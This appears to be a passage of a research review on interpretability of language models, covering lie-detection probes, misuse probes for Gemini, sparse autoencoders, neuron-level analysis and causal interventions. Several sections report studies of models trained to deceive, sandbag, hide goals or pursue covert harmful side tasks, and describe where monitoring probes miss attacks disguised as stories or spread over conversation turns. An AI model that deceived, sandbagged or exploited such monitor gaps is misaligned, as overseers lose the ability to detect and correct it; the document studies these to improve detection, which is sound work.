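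Their own probe was also trained on questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, which separates truth from compliance and from likelihood. It scored 1.000 on all the tests of correlates, as expected from its training, and 0.976 on the characters, which were not in its training data. The second result is better evidence that the correlates had caused the failures. But the list of correlates is probably incomplete, because on the newer Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on every test of correlates but only 0.171 on the characters.

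Sometimes the wording of replies is enough to identify most of the lies in a test set. One set in Liars' Bench contains lies about knowledge, where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the benchmark's standard probe scores 0.12 on this set for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, so a rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without using the model's activations.

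Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." The directions they had derived from honest and deceptive role-play separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did at Llama's middle layer. They had more success with a direction derived by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth.

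### Missing information or the wrong direction

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may lack the information, or training may have found a direction that works only on the training set. Yoo and Skapars (2026) separated these possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to deceive, and tested them on three other datasets. In two of these, a simulated trader conceals insider trading, first in a report and then under questioning. The third covers sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

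Yoo and Skapars first computed the top 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. Probes trained directly on the new datasets did well using only these components, so the components contained the relevant information. For each new dataset, they then used labelled examples to select a subset of the components, averaging between 8 and 15, and trained a probe on the original role-play data using only that subset. This "oracle" method needs labelled data that a real monitor would lack, but it shows how well a role-play probe could do with the right components.

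| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, questioning | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The oracle reached 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. To approach these scores without data from the new settings, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and rate how widely the contrast would apply. A probe on the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe's 0.706 and the oracle's 0.929. On sandbagging it closed 25% of the gap, but its score of 0.662 still made it a poor detector. The questioning dataset left too little room for improvement to be informative. The components the original probe relied on most transferred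 no better than the full activations, so its weights did not show which components would transfer well.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies an extreme case of the shortcut problem, in which two properties agree in every training example. In its game, a model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations to detect the truth is identical to one trained to detect the prescribed answer. No amount of ally data can separate the two, so in causal inference terms, the data do not identify what the probe measures. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to 1.

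Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for truth on rivals, averaged over three seeds. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The comparison is not entirely like for like, because the second probe had about twice as many examples. The prompt also states the true answer, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. When Jayabahu steered the model along the second probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, so the probe's success does not show that the model uses this information.

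Retraining a probe for each condition can also suggest a large change inside the model when a fixed probe shows little change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, trained once, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same conversations. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

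### Broader training data

If narrow training data is the problem, broader data should help, but the evidence is divided on how much. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on simple facts that Gemma 2 9B stated under an honest or a deceptive system prompt, and tested them on ten deception datasets. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, but probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer.

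The best single pair of prompts raised the average to only 0.721, but choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is too varied for a universal detector and that organisations should build probes for the threats they expect.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with far more varied data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balanced between honest statements and falsehoods. The falsehoods can usually be identified from the conversation. They tested probes trained on this data on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, slightly ahead of the best language models that monitored the agents' actions (0.977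 and 0.976). Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could detect from the text. Two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which is hard to explain by wording. On five of eight models with hidden goals, the probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997.

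Part of this transfer comes from the test method. After an agent acts, the test adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". Most of the training transcripts also end with a follow-up question, so adding one makes an unfamiliar situation more like the training data. On the models with hidden goals, comparing the model's own probabilities for the two answers worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

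More complex probes were not always necessary, since linear probes scored within 0.05 of them on most of the larger models. But on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, linear probes scored 0.89, while two designs that combine information across tokens and layers scored 0.98.

### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless computer code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99.13% of the requests in these long prompts.

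A made-up example shows how averaging can cause this. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5, each harmless token scores −0.1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.41, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens with the same 100 harmful ones, the average is about −0.1, so the probe misses the attack. Using the highest score instead would catch it, but then a single harmless token with a mistakenly high score could cause a false alarm in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

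The remedies differ mainly in how they balance these errors. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The design Kramár and colleagues selected for further study takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. They also searched about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The overall error in the table covers short and long prompts, conversations and disguised attacks, and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

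| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention in ten-token windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
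| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe without any change to its design, but took 22 times as much compute. Probes with ten-token windows did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues also trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the best run, but this helped much less than changing the design.

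One way to reduce errors with less compute is to let the probe decide clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

Other changes in the input still caused many misses. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of those that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% and 20.65%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the misuse probes in Google's public Gemini products, but they do not identify any detector in the table as the one deployed.

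### Failures that start in the model

Most of these failures come from the training data or the design of the probe. The Gemini probes failed on long prompts because they were trained only on short ones and pooled their scores badly. Changing either solved most of the problem. In the experiments by Jayabahu and by Yoo and Skapars, choosing better examples or components recovered the information from the same activations.

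Successful retraining is not conclusive, because the new probe may have found a new shortcut. For example, on the lies about knowledge in Liars' Bench, a retrained probe could score above 0.9 by detecting denials. Evidence that the activations contain the right information is stronger when the wording is identical, as in the test of hidden goals.

Training can also change how properties relate to each other inside a model. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after it. A probe trained on all kinds of lies together still worked on the chat model, so post-training had moved the information without removing it. Training a model against a probe can also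 weaken the probe.

A harder problem is that the model may not hold the belief that the researcher attributes to it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives evidence that models trained to lie for such experiments may not believe what they are supposed to be hiding. When a probe doesn't flag one of these "lies", the error may therefore be in the researcher's label rather than in the probe.

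Hollinsworth and colleagues found a possible example in a model they had trained to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers. Their probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, but only 2% when the system prompt said the user was on the free tier, where the model behaves normally. They suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, does not believe it has the goal of promoting the company. Any probe failure could be explained this way, so the explanation needs independent support. Another of their models, which deliberately fails at mathematics, provides some support, because the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Whether or not the explanation is right, a test could miss the harmful role if it is run while that role is inactive.

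*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 for deception that researchers had prompted, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for deception that arose without instruction. The cause of this failure is unclear. The detectors may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction, or the models may not represent their spontaneous false statements as false. Training a probe on spontaneous deception and testing it on replies with matched wording would help decide between these explanations, but it requires reliable labels for what the model believed.

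## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, and researchers hoped it would list the concepts a model uses, including ones nobody had thought to look for.

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from a token's vector. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, which once seemed the natural place to find a model's concepts, are the wrong unit because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons must store each concept as a pattern across many neurons. They used sparse autoencoders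 (SAEs) to try to recover those patterns.

### Training and labelling a dictionary

An encoder turns a layer's activation vector *h* into a longer list of numbers, *f*, and a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *h*, written ĥ:

f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

*E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of *D* is an entry in the dictionary, and the matching number in *f* gives the strength with which that entry is active. Training adjusts all four to minimise the average of

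L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the entries of *f*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers fix the length of each column of *D* at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking *f* and lengthening the columns. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *f*.

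*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries with up to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. On average, about 44 entries were active at a time.

The entries come without names. To label one, a researcher collects passages that activate it and asks a language model to describe what they have in common, such as "adverbs that express frequency". The researcher then gives a language model the description and some further passages, and scores how well it identifies the ones that activate the entry. A high score means the description predicts when the entry is active, but not that the original model uses the entry.

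### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a two-dimensional activation encodes an object's colour and shape. The first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, so a red circle gives (1, 1) and a blue square gives (−1, −1). Two dictionaries, each with four entries, can reconstruct all four objects perfectly:

- An attribute dictionary has entries for red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), circle (0, 1) and square (0, −1). A red circle activates two entries with strength 1, for a total of 2.
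- An object dictionary has one entry for each coloured shape, such as (0.71, 0.71) for a red circle. A red circle activates that entry alone, with strength 1.41.

The reconstruction error is zero for both, so the object dictionary has the lower loss, 1.41λ against 2λ. But the loss depends only on the activations, so it would be lower for the object dictionary whether the model had worked out colour and shape separately or had recognised four kinds of object. Leask and colleagues use a similar example to explain why the penalty encourages large dictionaries to merge separate concepts into one entry.

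The ranking also depends on the mix of texts, even when the model stays the same. Suppose some texts mention only a colour or only a shape, so that "red" alone gives (1, 0). The attribute dictionary needs one entry with strength 1, while the object dictionary has to combine "red circle" and "red square" at 0.71 each, again totalling 1.41. If a fraction *q* of the texts mention only one attribute, the average loss is (2 − q)λ for the attribute dictionary and 1.41λ for the object dictionary. The attribute dictionary therefore has the lower loss only if *q* is above about 0.59.

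### Different seeds

If an SAE recovers features that exist in the model, training it again should recover the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth feed-forward block of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 entries and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting points differed.

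The order of the entries is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the entries of the two SAEs one-to-one and maximises the average similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

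Only 42% of the entries met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared entries are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, entries that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions.

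Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs. This suggests that the low overlap isn't only due to the model having far more features than an SAE has entries, with each run finding a different sample of them, because larger dictionaries should then overlap more. Longer training did increase the overlap. SAEs with an explicit sparsity penalty also agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of entries in common. The 42% figure therefore describes one training recipe, and other recipes give quite different figures.

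Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models depended on the shared seed.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. To test completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 entries in one SAE, 657 (43%) had a similarity below 0.7 to every entry in an SAE half the size.

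These entries carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest entries in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs that activated this entry, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding the missing entries to the smaller SAE also improved its reconstructions on average.

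Many of the larger dictionary's other entries appeared to be combinations of simpler ones, which suggests that it was not simply a more complete dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE used about four of its entries to rebuild each direction. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

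The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained to rebuild, so the parts don't fully account for the originals. The unexplained part may include some of what makes the Einstein direction specific. But the parts closely resembled entries in an SAE of about the same size trained directly on GPT-2's activations, as one would expect if the larger SAE had merged features the way the object dictionary merges colour and shape. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

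### Features in random networks

Comparisons with untrained networks undermined some probing results, and they are also a problem for the scores researchers give to SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models after replacing the parameters with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In some copies they randomised the token vectors too, and in others they kept the trained ones. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no SAE feature could respond consistently to a word.

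They then sampled 100 entries from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and score them. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the randomised copies overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAE features of trained models are illusory. A random network carries traces of its input words, so an SAE can find an entry that is active on a single word and therefore easy to describe. In the trained model, but not in the random copies, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. An average score hides this difference because it counts an accurate description of a trivial feature as much as one of an abstract feature. Heap and colleagues also cite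 work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Different training text

As in the coloured-shapes example, the training data affects what SAEs find in real models. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, looked for refusal in a small Qwen chat model. An SAE trained on general web text and books could not express the model's refusal direction as a combination of a few entries. One trained on chatbot conversations gave a sparser and more interpretable account of the same direction. The company Goodfire similarly found, in *understanding and steering llama 3*, that chatbot conversations produced the most effective features for chat applications.

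A concept missing from an SAE may therefore still be present in the model. For example, an auditor who searches the dictionary for signs of deception may find none only because the SAE's training text contained too little deception for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

### SAE features as detectors

Another way to judge a dictionary is to test whether it helps with a task that has a right answer. If the entries match the model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data than one that uses thousands of raw coordinates, and should be less likely to learn a shortcut.

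Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and out-of-distribution test data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets. But when the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probing methods brought no consistent improvement under any of the conditions. SAEs could also expose spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but the researchers found simpler methods that did about as well.

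Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results in March 2025. It trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt that were absent from training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on the new kinds. A probe on a single SAE entry could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, although one would hope that a dictionary of real concepts would help probes generalise. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probes.

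Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded some information relevant to harmful intent. Linear probes also did worse on new prompts when they used the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The team then lowered the priority of SAE research, as part of the broader change of strategy that Google DeepMind described that December.

These experiments show that interpretable features don't automatically keep working when the inputs change, but they don't settle whether the features are real. A probe has the advantage of being trained on labels for the property being tested, and "harmful intent" may be the researcher's category, which the model represents through many narrower ones. SAEs may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

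### Making dictionaries reproducible

Some researchers have tried to make SAEs more consistent. Paulo and Belrose describe work that trained two TopK SAEs from different seeds and forced them to align, which improved both SAEs. Archetypal SAEs, designed for vision models, require each dictionary entry to be close to a weighted average of real activations, which restricts the entries that training can produce. Matryoshka SAEs address the merging of concepts. They require a small group of entries to reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on, so general concepts keep their own entries as the dictionary grows.

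Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a canonical set of features. Principal component analysis finds the same components every time, but few people would take them for the model's concepts. If researchers force two SAEs to learn the same features, the match is no longer independent evidence that those features exist.

A stronger guarantee can be proved under strict conditions. Hillar and Sommer's *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (2015) considers data in which every point is an exact combination of at most *k* dictionary entries, and in which no two different combinations of that size give the same point. With enough suitably varied data, any dictionary of the same size that also rebuilds every point from at most *k* entries must match the original, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

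The coloured shapes violate the second condition when *k* is 2. Equal amounts of red and blue cancel to (0, 0), and so do equal amounts of circle and square. In a real language model, the reconstructions are inexact and nobody knows how many features there are. The theorem also does not establish whether training will reach the unique answer. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss's many local minima, solutions that no small adjustment improves.

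### The return to single neurons

Neurons avoid one problem with sparse autoencoder features, because they are part of the model and do not depend on a second training run. They also differ mathematically from other directions. The residual stream's coordinates have no special status, because the model would behave in essentially the same way if someone rotated the stream and adjusted every component that reads from it or writes to it. Rotating the neurons, however, would change the model's behaviour, because a feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

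In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped to discover the early examples of polysemanticity, now believes that he and others misread them. The neuron for cats and cars, for instance, seems to detect a V shape found in both. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

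Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. The figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could easily call its triggers unrelated.

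*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in prompts about a password-cracking tool and in prompts about the fourth Gospel. In both, it adds "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

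The qualification "at once" matters because a neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another without counting against the claim. Three months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, had described neurons as polysemantic because their contributions depend on context. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of this disagreement arises because researchers use different criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and a unit can pass one and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron fails a criterion based on the subjects that activate it but passes one based on its output.

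Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text. Random text is an easy comparison. In a more demanding test, a model used the descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

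The sparsity figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear meaning, an explanation of a single token would still be extremely long. In Goodfire's model, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

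Other researchers were cautious about Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

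Independent evidence supports neurons as a unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The evidence from vision is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons.

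Even if neurons are the right units for feed-forward blocks, they may not be for the residual stream. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, the feed-forward blocks would have natural units, but the residual stream would have overlapping directions, and researchers would still need some way to separate them.

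Neurons and SAE features have similar records as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

A neuron description based on ordinary documents may not hold on unusual text, where models are most likely to behave unexpectedly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the company used and proposes harder ones: gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

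## What steering, ablation and patching prove

A neuron or a dictionary entry can be described accurately and still make no difference to the model's answers. Researchers test whether it makes a difference by changing it and comparing the outputs. These interventions are the field's standard response to the criticism that its findings are only correlations.

### Four procedures

Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as an attention head. The crudest version replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other text.

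Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that component's output with the stored one. If the model completes the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component appears to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

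Steering adds a direction *v* to the activations *h*:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the size and sign of the change to the activations. To find a direction for politeness, a researcher might subtract the average activations on rude replies from the average on polite ones. Adding this direction should make replies politer, and subtracting it should make them ruder.

Interchange interventions test a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. Suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. It might first work out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compare the two results. On the input (A, A, B, C), the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no". On a second input, (D, E, F, F), the left pair does not match. If we copy that left-hand result into the first calculation, neither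 pair matches and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". The researcher makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether its answer changes in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarises many such swaps:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tested

The left-hand result may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher has to find out what to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps a fixed number of those coordinates between the two inputs, rotates back and lets the rest of the network run. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps that were not in the training data. With a single coordinate, DAS amounts to finding one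 direction *v* of length 1, and the swap from a source input *s* is

h′ = h + (v · hₛ − v · h) v

This leaves *h* unchanged except along *v*, where it takes the value from the source.

### Redundancy and backup

Suppose a model classifies a review as favourable if component A or component B is on. A responds to words of praise, and B responds to a five-star rating.

| Intervention | Praise and five stars | Praise only | Neither |
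|---|---|---|---|
| None | favourable | favourable | unfavourable |
| Remove A | favourable | unfavourable | unfavourable |
| Remove A and B | unfavourable | unfavourable | unfavourable |
| Switch A on | favourable | favourable | favourable |

When both components are on, removing A changes nothing, even though the model is using it. Switching A on is enough for a favourable verdict, but not necessary. A researcher who ablated A only on five-star reviews would wrongly conclude that it does nothing, and one who ablated it only on reviews without a rating would think the model always needs it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Méloux and colleagues, in their "dead salmon" paper, consider it one of the main reasons causal methods mislead in large networks.

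In language models, B may also become more active once A is gone. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport someone played. They measured how much each layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer raised that score more than before, and some late feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the score lowered it less. The compensation was only partial, but it is still surprising because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours backups.

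Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability), but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from token to token, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

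Perhaps 30% of this repair comes from normalisation rather than backup components. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where no later component could compensate. Replacing a head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive.

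A small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant, because other components can take over its role when it is removed. Ablating components together can expose these backups, but there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs.

### The subspace illusion

Patching can err in the opposite direction and credit a component with a job it does not normally do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units that simply returns its input. For an input *x* the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

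y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Now we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activations (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) differ along *v*, but only because of the first unit. The patch spreads that difference over both units and produces (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if *v* carried the input. But the third unit still holds 1. The patch changes the output through the second unit, which is normally dormant, by giving it a value that no real input would.

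Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Anna and Tom met at work, and Tom handed a letter to", which should continue with "Anna". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to search for a direction carrying this signal in the residual stream and, at the same depth, in the neurons of a feed-forward block that the earlier work had found to play no significant part. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They tested every direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

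The table measures success by the share of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that the patch removed, and by how often the model's answer changed to the wrong name. A share above 100% means the patch reversed the model's preference on average. The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that has no effect on later computation. The output weights determine it exactly for the feed-forward block, but for the residual stream it is an approximation based on what three name-copying heads read.

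| What they patched | Gap removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
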